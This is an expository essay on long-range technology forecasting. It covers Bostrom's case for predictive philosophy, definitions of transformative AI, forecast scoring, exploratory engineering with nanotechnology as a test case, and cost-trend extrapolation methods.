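# Long-range technology forecasts and the case for thinking about them now

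## How a forecast becomes a reason to think about something now

A long-range technology forecast is a claim about a technology at least ten years ahead. It can be about whether the technology is possible, when it will arrive, or what it will do to the world. Planners use such forecasts to decide what to build and buy. Some philosophers, economists and grantmakers also use them to argue that a technology that may be decades off deserves serious thought today, because it could reshape the far future. Artificial intelligence is the main example at present, though people have made the same argument about nanotechnology, the construction of devices atom by atom.

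### Bostrom's proposal

Nick Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) made an early version of the case. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, proposed a new type of philosophy whose aim is prediction, because science and technology were advancing so quickly. According to the essay, scientific knowledge had doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and computer processors doubled in speed about every 18 months. Bostrom argued that at this pace some questions that look idle become urgent, such as what a machine far cleverer than any human would want, or whether a civilisation is likely to survive learning to build self-replicating machines.

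For this work Bostrom wanted what he called a polymath, or generalised scientist, who knows enough of many sciences to take on problems that specialists find too broad and so leave to politicians, the popular press or nobody. He argued that a panel of experts could not replace the polymath, because whoever weighs the experts' contributions has to understand the basics of every field to see which contributions matter. Bostrom accepted that nobody can master all of science any more, and thought the world would need specialists as much as ever. He asked only that some first-class minds work full time on the overview.

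Philosophers have a role in long-range forecasting partly because several sciences began within philosophy, and partly because training in analyzing concepts helps where the concepts are still vague. Bostrom's more surprising reason was that some old philosophical puzzles have consequences for prediction. His first example was the Doomsday argument of the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. In an analogy for the argument, one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and you can't tell which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn and get number 7. If you started with even odds, the chance that this is the ten-ball urn is now (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/1,000,000), or about 0.99999. Carter and Leslie treat a living person's place in the order of human births, roughly the sixty-billionth, like the number on the ball. That rank is much more likely if 100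 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will, so they conclude that humanity is more likely to end early than it seemed. Bostrom was unsure whether the argument works, but settling that takes philosophy and probability theory, and the answer bears on how long humanity is likely to last.

In the essay, Bostrom also gave a better than 50 percent chance that superintelligence, a system that drastically outperforms the best humans in every way, would exist within 40 years, or by about 2037. He answered readers who would dismiss this as speculation by arguing that "we can't know anything about these matters" is itself a philosophical thesis and needs an argument like any other. People will also base large decisions on guesses about the future whether or not they notice they are guessing, so anyone who thinks it pointless to reason about those guesses bears the burden of proof.

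That is a good reply to someone who refuses to guess, but it leaves open how much better a careful guess is than a careless one when the subject is forty years away. The appeal to speed also supports both sides, because fast progress brings the technology nearer but makes whatever somebody worked out in 1997 outdated sooner. Yet Bostrom closed by suggesting that, with so much at stake, the best thing readers could do for the world might be to turn their own work toward the goals of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits. That advice needs much more support than the fact that technology is moving fast.

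### The five steps

Spelled out, the case for working on a distant technology now needs all of the following:

1. The technology is possible under known physical law. This is a feasibility claim, and it carries no date.
2. The technology will arrive within some relevant period, with some stated probability. This is a timing claim.
3. Its effects will be large and will last.
4. Work on it now does more good than the same work later, when people will know more.
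5. That work does more good than anything else the same people could do with their time.

Bostrom had something to say about the first three. His essay's Technology Postulate lists technologies, several of which he thought feasible within 70 years. His track hypothesis is that civilisations like ours tend to settle into one of a few lasting courses. The essay contains little about the value of early work, or how it ranks among other uses of time, beyond the pace of progress and the size of the stakes.

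Because the case needs every step, it is natural to write it as a product:

value of one hour of work = *p* × *q* × *s* × *t* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the technology is possible, and *q* is the chance that it arrives in the period if it is possible. The size of its effect is *s* per year, and the effect lasts *t* years. The last factor, *d*, is the share of the total effect that one hour of work today improves, beyond what people would have managed later anyway. The final step is to compare the result with the value of an hour spent on the best alternative.

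The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.25, and the technology adds or destroys 100 million years of good life each year for 50 years. Suppose also that an hour of work now shifts one billionth of that total in the right direction. The hour is then worth 0.8 × 0.25 × 100,000,000 × 50 × 0.000000001 = 1 year of good life. If an hour spent on some present-day problem yields 0.1 years, an hour spent on the distant technology does ten times as much good.

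Now suppose that only *d* changes. If people closer to the date will redo most of the early work with better information, an hour today might shift only a hundredth as much as before. The product would then fall to 0.01, a tenth of what the alternative gives. Higher estimates for the other steps may not close the gap. Even if the technology were certain to be possible and to arrive on time, the hour would be worth only 0.05, half of what the alternative gives.

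A probability cannot exceed 1, so someone who already thinks the technology is 80 percent likely to be possible can raise the estimate by at most a quarter by becoming more certain. Duration has no such limit. If the effect lasts 50,000 years instead of 50, even the weakened hour is worth 10 years of good life, a hundred times as much as the alternative. Arguments of this kind therefore often rest on the far future, which makes them fragile, because the factor that contributes most to the result is one that nobody has been able to observe. Errors also multiply, so if size, duration and difference made are each ten times too high, the answer is a thousand times too high. Early work can also make things worse, in which case *d* is negative.

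People who make this argument seriously rarely estimate every factor. Holden Karnofsky came closer than most on timing in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He put the chance of what he called transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1 percent or more. He added that without this view, AI would probably still have been a focus area for the grantmaker, but with a lower priority. Using 1 percent instead of 10 would make the product ten times smaller, and Karnofsky said that his estimate rested on a large number of undocumented conversations, so outsiders had no good way to check it.

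Economists have recently taken a different approach. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a September 2025 conference whose organisers told participants to assume that a very powerful AI exists and to work out what follows for their own field. The justification given is that a "non-zero probability scenario" merits rigorous study when its implications could be so large. "Non-zero" is a weak reason by itself, since a one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero. An earlier draft by the same three economists, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), supplies some of what is missing. It argues that social change from AI would probably come slowly and then suddenly, and that if economists waited for the finished technology, it might be too late to soften the harm. This is a reasonable argument about *d*, though the draft puts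 no number on it.

### What counts as transformative

The usual standard for the size of a technology's effect comes from Karnofsky, who roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. By extension, a "transformative technology" ordinarily means one that people expect to change society about as much as those revolutions did.

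Because this left a lot to judgement, Karnofsky offered a more detailed version, which an AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. He meant the term to be less demanding than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, so an AI that was brilliant at designing experiments but poor at everything else might qualify.

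Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, wrote a short note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, because most people who encountered the definition thought it meant a "fourth industrial revolution", which is a smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the original industrial revolution is much larger than any other, including the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

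Other writers have set the threshold for transformative AI higher or lower than Karnofsky did. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four definitions then in use, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and this top level is the one that matches Karnofsky's use of "transformative". All three levels require practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. This criterion concerns how long an effect lasts, whereas most rival definitions concern how big it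 is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology has clearly produced change on the radical level. Clusters of technologies did, along with much else in society, though they think AI may be closer to a cluster than to one invention.

Economists prefer thresholds they can measure. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set theirs at growth in total-factor productivity (output per unit of labour, machinery and other inputs combined) of at least 3 to 5 times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Their 2024 draft mentions a much higher threshold that some observers use, 30 percent annual growth in real output. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with more than 23 years at 3 percent. The draft also includes an objection to thresholds based on counting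 automated tasks, such as the proposal that AI should do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The set of human tasks changes as machines take them over, and machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) set the highest bar, defining transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. *The Economics of p(doom)* places this somewhat above AGI, whereas Karnofsky wanted a term that also covered AI short of AGI. Both papers quote Karnofsky's definition alongside their own as if they were equivalent, but they differ enough that two forecasters who both say "transformative AI by 2040" may expect very different things. For example, a world in which productivity grows four times as fast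 as before, while people still do plenty of jobs better than any machine, would meet Karnofsky's definition but not the one in these papers.

### Stating and scoring a forecast

Vague terms are one reason it is so hard to tell whether a forecast came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) compares a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Anyone can check the first, but checking the second requires deciding what counts as reliable. Muehlhauser set the threshold for "long-range" at ten years, though the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long-range forecasting* notes that no definition is generally accepted.

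A forecast often starts with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Karnofsky observed that two transitions of the relevant size had occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. He used this only to show that another would not be unprecedented, but it also shows how much a base rate depends on the period chosen. Two events in 10,000 years come to about 0.4 percent for any 20-year period, while one event in 300 years comes to nearly 7 percent. These rates differ more than fifteenfold, so forecasters have to say which period they are counting and why. Karnofsky's own estimate of 10 percent is higher than both because he also looked at recent progress in AI.

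A forecast of a date usually comes as a range. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the date, with a 10% chance on either side. For example, in a 2014 survey, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines able to do most human jobs. Each researcher's 10% and 90% years mark the ends of an 80% interval. A researcher who sees more than a 10% chance that the technology never comes can't name a 90% year, so their interval has no upper end. Karnofsky thought this was the most useful survey available, but he had major reservations about it and all the others, mainly because he believed people answer such questions without much thought. He put much more weight on discussing recent progress in detail with a few AI researchers he knew.

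Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events they call 70 percent likely occur. Calibration is valuable but limited. Prieto (2022) illustrates this in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* with an imaginary stock market that stays flat overall. Someone who gives every randomly chosen share a 50 percent chance of rising next month is perfectly calibrated but will never make any money. They lack resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to the things that happen and low ones to the things that don't.

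The Brier score takes in both. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*f* − *y*)²

where *f* is the probability stated for each event, *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *n* is the number of forecasts. Say 80 percent, and the event happens: the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Confidence is cheap when right and costly when wrong. Over ten such forecasts with eight hits the average is 0.16. With only six hits it is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 percent every time. An honest 60 percent would have scored 0.24.

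All of this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but the argument about distant technologies tends to depend on a few large claims. Bostrom's forecast of superintelligence can be checked around 2037. If it is read as exactly 50 percent, it will score 0.25 whatever happens. Comparing published scores also requires checking that they use the same scale. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known forecasting tournaments, used a version that doubles the figure for yes-or-no questions, so Prieto had to halve a published 0.42 to 0.21 before comparing it with Open Philanthropy's own results.

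## Showing that a technology is possible before it can be built

A claim that a machine is possible has no date, so nobody can give it a Brier score. It may still be true even if nobody has built the machine fifty years later. It needs another kind of support, mainly from limits set by physical law, a natural example that already does something similar, or a design that would work using only known physics.

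### Physical limits and natural examples

Physical law is most useful for ruling things out, such as a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in. For other machines, physical limits show how much improvement is possible. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. In 1992 the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed logic gates that would lose less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switch, a figure that appears in Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). That is below the limit, so the gates could work only if they switched without erasing information. The limit narrows the choice of design, but it can't show that anyone will manage to build the gates.

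Drexler also thinks that physical limits show where technology is heading. The Edge piece *Drexler's Law* gives two of his "laws": physical technology evolves toward the limits set by physical law, and a technology close to those limits must build with atomic precision. The first law is a forecast about people, since it assumes that somebody will keep paying for the next improvement.

A natural example is stronger evidence, because it proves that a working version can exist. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, called the living cell an existence proof of a limited form of nanotechnology, since a cell copies itself and makes a broad range of proteins. He added that evolution has confined cells mostly to soft carbon structures, so they are poor evidence about machines made of stiff, diamond-like material. Cells also don't show how to make the first machine. The National Research Council's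 *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains that a bacterial ribosome (the part of the cell that builds proteins) will assemble itself in a test tube from about 55 proteins and a few RNA molecules, but other ribosomes had to make those proteins first.

The brain plays the same role for machine intelligence. It shows that ordinary matter can think on about 20 watts of power, but not that anything can think better than a brain. Bostrom supported that further claim by arguing that a copy of a brain's structure in faster material would think faster, since signals travel much more slowly in brains than in electronic circuits. He admitted that this argument was very oversimplified. Other writers have gone beyond feasibility and used estimates of the brain's processing power to predict when computers would match it.

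### Exploratory engineering

Drexler's own method, exploratory engineering, covers machines that have no close natural example. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, a design in this method leads to an understanding of what some future factory could produce, rather than to a product as in standard engineering.

A designer picks a capability, such as reaching orbit, and sketches a machine that would have it, using only well-tested physics and materials with known properties. The designer assumes unfavorable values for uncertain quantities and leaves a wide margin. The machine doesn't have to be cheap, elegant or buildable with today's tools. If the design still works on paper, future engineers with better tools should be able to do at least as well. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) therefore describes such a design as a lower bound on what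 future technology can do.

Drexler's model for this is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who published a study of space travel by rocket in 1903. A rocket moves by throwing mass backward. When it throws out a small mass d*m* at exhaust speed *v*ₑ, its own speed rises by *v*ₑ × d*m*/*m*, where *m* is everything still on board. Adding up these small gains until the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation:

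Δ*v* = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the total change in speed, *m*₀ is the mass at the start and *m*₁ is the mass at the end. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The exhaust from a good engine burning hydrogen with oxygen, a combination Tsiolkovsky proposed, leaves at about 4.4 km/s. The starting mass must then be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times the final mass. Fuel and oxygen make up 88 percent of the rocket's mass at takeoff, and the other 12 percent must include the tanks, the engines and the cargo, which is difficult but plausible. At an exhaust speed of 1 km/s, closer to that of a gunpowder rocket, the ratio would be about 12,000, which is too high for anyone to build as a single-stage rocket.

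Fifty-four years before Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, anyone who knew the equation could work out that chemical rockets might get there. Nobody could have used it to predict the date, because it has no term for wars, budgets or skill in metalworking. According to Futurismic's account, the physics of propulsion was already well understood in the early twentieth century, but there was no way to make large aerospace vehicles. The lower bound held even though the engineers chose a different design. Sputnik's rocket burned kerosene instead of hydrogen, and made up for the slower exhaust by dropping its empty boosters on the way.

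Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler as saying that the same method, applied today, shows what atomically precise technology could do. The comparison calls for caution. Tsiolkovsky is a famous example because he was right, and the method needs to be judged on its failures too. His conclusion also rested on one short equation and an exhaust speed that people could estimate from chemistry, while a design with thousands of moving molecular parts depends on many more steps, any of which could be wrong. The summary of a Drexler lecture in the Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013) is suitably modest, claiming only that the method answers a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

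### Nanotechnology, 1959 to 2015

Nanotechnology is a hard test of the method because the claims were large and for decades nobody could check them. In a 1959 talk, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman argued that physics does not prevent people from arranging matter atom by atom. Drexler turned this into a research programme, beginning with a 1981 paper on molecular engineering. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", tiny machines that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern and could copy themselves. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, was more technical and more cautious. In its mature form, the technology would be a factory, perhaps the size of a desktop, in which fixed machinery guides reactive molecules into place to make products from a limited set of common elements.

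Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler regards the analysis in his 1986 book as more uncertain than that in his 1992 book. This matters because many critics attacked the assemblers described in the first book, while many defenders responded by citing the factories described in the second.

*Nanosystems* describes devices that would each perform more than a million operations per second, and a system of them that would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. In 10,000 seconds one device performs 10¹⁰ operations, so if each operation places one atom, the job needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Nobody could make that many by hand, so most of the rest of the vision depends on self-copying. The book claims that production systems could double themselves in under 10,000 seconds. If that rate held at every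 size, a single device would become 5 × 10¹⁵ after about 52 doublings, or six days.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. He argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat for enough of them to fit around a reaction, since they are made of atoms themselves. He also argued that they would be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger can't be released on command. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make most of the hard materials Drexler wanted, and that pushing two molecules together along a few directions doesn't produce precise chemistry. They published their exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, and nobody Open Philanthropy spoke to in 2015 thought it had settled the question.

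Official reviews didn't settle the question either. Britain's Royal Society dismissed molecular manufacturing in a 2004 report, but Open Philanthropy found that only two of the report's pages dealt with the subject, and that these seemed to be about the 1986 idea. The US National Research Council carried out a more careful review at the request of Congress, and its committee held a workshop with experts in 2005. The committee didn't identify a specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it judged that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It argued that showing a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. It compared Drexler's work both to Tsiolkovsky's paper and to studies of space elevators, which depend on a cable material that exists only in theory. When the review was published in 2006, there was no way to know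 which comparison would turn out to be better.

The committee also noted that when parts assemble themselves without error correction, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of parts, until almost nothing comes out right. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that link to the theoretical models and help guide the long-term vision. Drexler continued to argue from models. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), he held that computer modelling of stiff structures shows that factory-style systems can carry out such manufacturing.

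By 2015 the people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but they disagreed about how much of it was. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a few materials. Richard Jones, another physicist, couldn't see how anyone would get from soft, biological machines to hard ones, though he couldn't rule it out on technical grounds.

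### What experiments had shown by 2026

The best evidence so far comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current. The company's researchers reverse this arrangement by standing tall molecules upright on a surface and bringing a flat piece of silicon toward them. Each molecule acts both as the microscope's tip and as a tool that can react with the silicon.

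In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used such tools to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. A coat of hydrogen keeps the silicon from reacting. The team removes two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, then removes the iodine atom that caps the tool. They line up the tool with the bare spot, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. The carbon pair bonds to the silicon, and its bond to the tool breaks when the surfaces move apart. All of this happens at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

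It worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team repeated the process to draw an X out of nine pairs, 18 atoms in all. They then added a second pair on top of a first to make four-carbon chains, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. The hardest step, completing two such chains side by side, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

These results answer part of Smalley's objection by showing that he was wrong about this reaction, at least. Future Timeline (2026) points out that the tool carries the carbon as part of its own structure, rather than picking up an atom and dropping it like a pair of tweezers. The tool only has to move in and out along a line, and it forms the intended bond nine times in ten.

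The experiments also support the National Research Council's caution about theory. For the transfer to work, the bond between the carbon and the tool has to break before the bond between the carbon and the silicon. Calculations on small model molecules found that the two bonds differ in strength by only about one percent, and that the carbon-tool bond is slightly stronger. A simulation of the whole motion did reproduce the transfer, but a designer who compared only bond strengths could not have reliably predicted it.

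The results in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) depended heavily on such details. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coat, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of its one germanium atom. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 degrees and 100 at 77 degrees above absolute zero. The team also used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. The record is impressive, but it is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 2 percent.

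An error rate of 2 percent would be excellent in most laboratories but far too high for manufacturing, where making a kilogram of product takes something like 10²⁵ steps. With a 93 percent success rate per step and no repairs, nine steps in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Blue and colleagues could sometimes remove a stray silicon atom afterwards, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

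Current systems are just as far from the required speed. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had built an AI system that moves single molecules. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, the system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper in about 900 moves over more than 25 hours. That is tens of millions of times slower than the rate in *Nanosystems*, and sliding molecules over copper is easier than building a solid object out of strong bonds.

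The softer, biological route has problems too. DNA origami, which folds strands of DNA into chosen shapes, now has uses in sensors and drug delivery research, but *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) lists stability, scale and manufacturing among the remaining barriers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) also calls scaling up a huge technical barrier, because building from the bottom up adds points where something can fail.

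Researchers have shown that mechanical motion can place and remove particular atoms and make strong bonds at chosen places. The case for fast, nearly error-free factories that copy themselves is still only theoretical, as it was in 1992. The feasibility claim is now more likely to be true, but mainly for the small first step of manipulating atoms and bonds.

Some of the early attention led fairly directly to the Ottawa experiments. The essay *Mechanosynthesis* connects them to more than two decades of theoretical work by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who designed molecular tools and studied how they might fail. Both are co-authors of the 2026 papers. The Foresight Institute (2007), a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, published working papers for a nanotechnology roadmap that list three requirements for atomic assembly: a site that can bind, a way of delivering the right atom to it, and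 protection against the wrong ones. The Ottawa procedure meets all three. But the experiments also rely on microscopes and hydrogen-removal methods from ordinary surface science, and on money from the Canadian government and a banknote printer. It is hard to say how much later the experiments would have happened without Drexler.

Early work on the technology's dangers has produced less. In 2015, Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether policy research would help while experts still disagreed about whether the technology was feasible. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours treats low investment in the technology as a reason for less urgency. Drexler has moved on to research on AI risk, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

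### Bostrom's Technology Postulate

Nanotechnology was one of six items in Bostrom's Technology Postulate of 1997. Provided civilisation survives, it runs, "several" of them will be technologically feasible within 70 years, which means by 2067. About 29 of those years have passed, and the list looks like this at the end of 2026:

- Superhuman intelligence is the furthest along. AI systems outperform the best people at a growing range of intellectual work, but no system yet does so in every way, which is what Bostrom's definition requires.
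- Constant happiness is not available. Bostrom hoped for drugs that lift mood indefinitely without side effects or addiction, and no such drug exists.
- Unlimited life span has seen little visible progress. The longest documented human life is still 122 years, and the woman who lived it died in 1997.
- Uploading a person into a computer is far off. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion.
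- Starting to colonise the galaxy depends on what counts. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that space colonisation was already feasible but prohibitively expensive. No colony anywhere can support itself without supplies from Earth.
- Drexler's nanotechnology has reached the stage of single reactions, a few atoms at a time.

Of the six items on Bostrom's list, one is close and another may already have been feasible when he wrote it, depending on what "feasible" means. It is too early to call the postulate wrong. Some of the items also depend on others. Bostrom expected superintelligence to lead quickly to nanotechnology, and he thought uploading would probably need nanotechnology first. Several could therefore arrive together, or one obstacle could delay most of them.

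Bostrom called the postulate falsifiable, and his first version more or less is, once someone specifies what number "several" means. The 1998 version is much harder to test because it uses a longer list and allows for "other changes that are equally profound". A defender in 2067 could claim that almost any large change counts.

### Possible, built, affordable, adopted

Some of the confusion comes from using "feasible" for several different stages. A technology can be possible without anyone having built it, built without being affordable, and affordable without many people using it. Inventions have stalled at every stage:

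- Possible: Charles Babbage designed his second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in the 1840s. Nobody built one until the Science Museum in London completed its calculating section in 1991, to a precision that Victorian workshops could have reached. It worked.
- Built: the American ship *Savannah* carried cargo and passengers under nuclear power from 1962. It cost more to run than ships that burned oil, and the US government retired it after about ten years.
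- Affordable: Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, costs poor farmers no more than other rice seed. More than 25 years after its invention hardly anyone grows it, and a court in the Philippines revoked that country's approval in 2024.
- Adopted: airships carried paying passengers before the First World War and across the Atlantic in the 1930s. After the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, aeroplanes took over.

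An argument about how a technology will change the world usually needs all four stages, and a good piece of exploratory engineering supports only the first.

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Luke Muehlhauser reports his impression, after tracking down many old predictions, that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will become feasible. Futurists did far better on feasibility as long as they didn't grossly violate known physics, but they were often too optimistic about dates. They were also bad at predicting which inventions would make commercial sense and what the long-term social effects would be. A reader made a similar point in the comments about airships, which forecasters imagined capturing cities and sinking navies. The reader attributed their error to details like frame strength and wind drag.

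This is weak evidence, as Muehlhauser acknowledges. He had no systematic survey, and he asked whether anyone wanted to write a doctoral thesis on the question. Another reader warned that unless someone chooses the old predictions by a fixed rule, famous successes and spectacular failures will dominate the sample. For technologies whose feasibility was still undecided, Muehlhauser looked at whether expert opinion was moving toward the futurists or away from them. It was moving toward those who believed in human-level AI, though opinion can also shift for bad reasons.

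Futurists would look better on feasibility than on dates even if they were equally careless about both. A dated forecast fails if the event hasn't happened by then, while a claim that something is possible can be proved right at any time and can almost never be ruled out for good. Researchers have scored whole collections of old forecasts, but mostly on whether things happened by the stated time.

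## Estimating when a technology will arrive

To predict when a technology will arrive, forecasters usually start with a trend in its cost or performance, an estimate of the resources it needs, the number of years people have tried without success, or the opinions of the people working on it. Getting a date from any of these requires an assumption that the data don't contain, and much of the error comes from that assumption.

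### Extending a trend

The simplest method assumes that a price will keep changing at the rate it has changed so far. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

*p*ₜ = *p*₀ × e^(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the cost today, *p*ₜ is the cost after *t* years, and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling.

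Wright's law, which the American engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft factories, ties cost to experience, while Moore's law ties it to time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20 and the total doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7 percent a year, so the two laws give much the same forecast as long as production grows steadily. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them on past data and found that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size. The choice between them matters more to a government that is thinking of doubling its orders, because the extra orders would bring the price down sooner under Wright's law but make no difference under Moore's law.

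*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a formula for how far off such forecasts tend to be. It treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by *μ* plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent, so a lucky year leaves all later prices lower. The forecaster doesn't know *μ* and estimates it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes.

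A forecast *τ* years ahead then has two sources of error. The future shocks add up, and each contributes *K*² to the variance, for a total of *K*²*τ*. The estimate of *μ* is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *K*²/*m*. Because the forecaster repeats that mistake in every one of the *τ* years, it contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together:

variance of the error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with an average of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. Five years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (5 + 25/33), or 0.13. The standard deviation is 0.36, so the price will typically be within a factor of 1.4 of the forecast. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 400/33), or 0.72, and the factor is 2.3. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, so the central forecast for 2033 is 11 cents, and the price should have about a two-in-three chance of being between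 5 and 26 cents.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond used the price records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, to make more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. They based each forecast on only six years of prices and compared it with what happened next. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is because good years tend to follow good years, and the simple formula assumes that they don't. Correcting for this raises the 20-year factor for solar panels from 2.3 to about 3.2. A smaller correction, needed because *K* is also an estimate, multiplies the average squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 1.07 for 33 yearly changes but 2 for five.

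A price forecast can be used to estimate when a technology will become cheap enough for a particular use. If a new use of solar power needs panels at a tenth of their 2013 price, the trend reaches that price in 23 years. The simple formula gives a 10 percent chance that the price will be that low after 14 years and a 90 percent chance after 42. Correcting for runs of good and bad years widens this 80 percent interval to about 12 to 55 years, even though the technology has a third of a century of good data.

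The test also covered only technologies whose costs had fallen. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a planner in 1956, when the first commercial nuclear power station opened, couldn't have known which technologies to drop. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000. A technology that nobody has built, such as Drexler's desktop factory, has no price record to extend.

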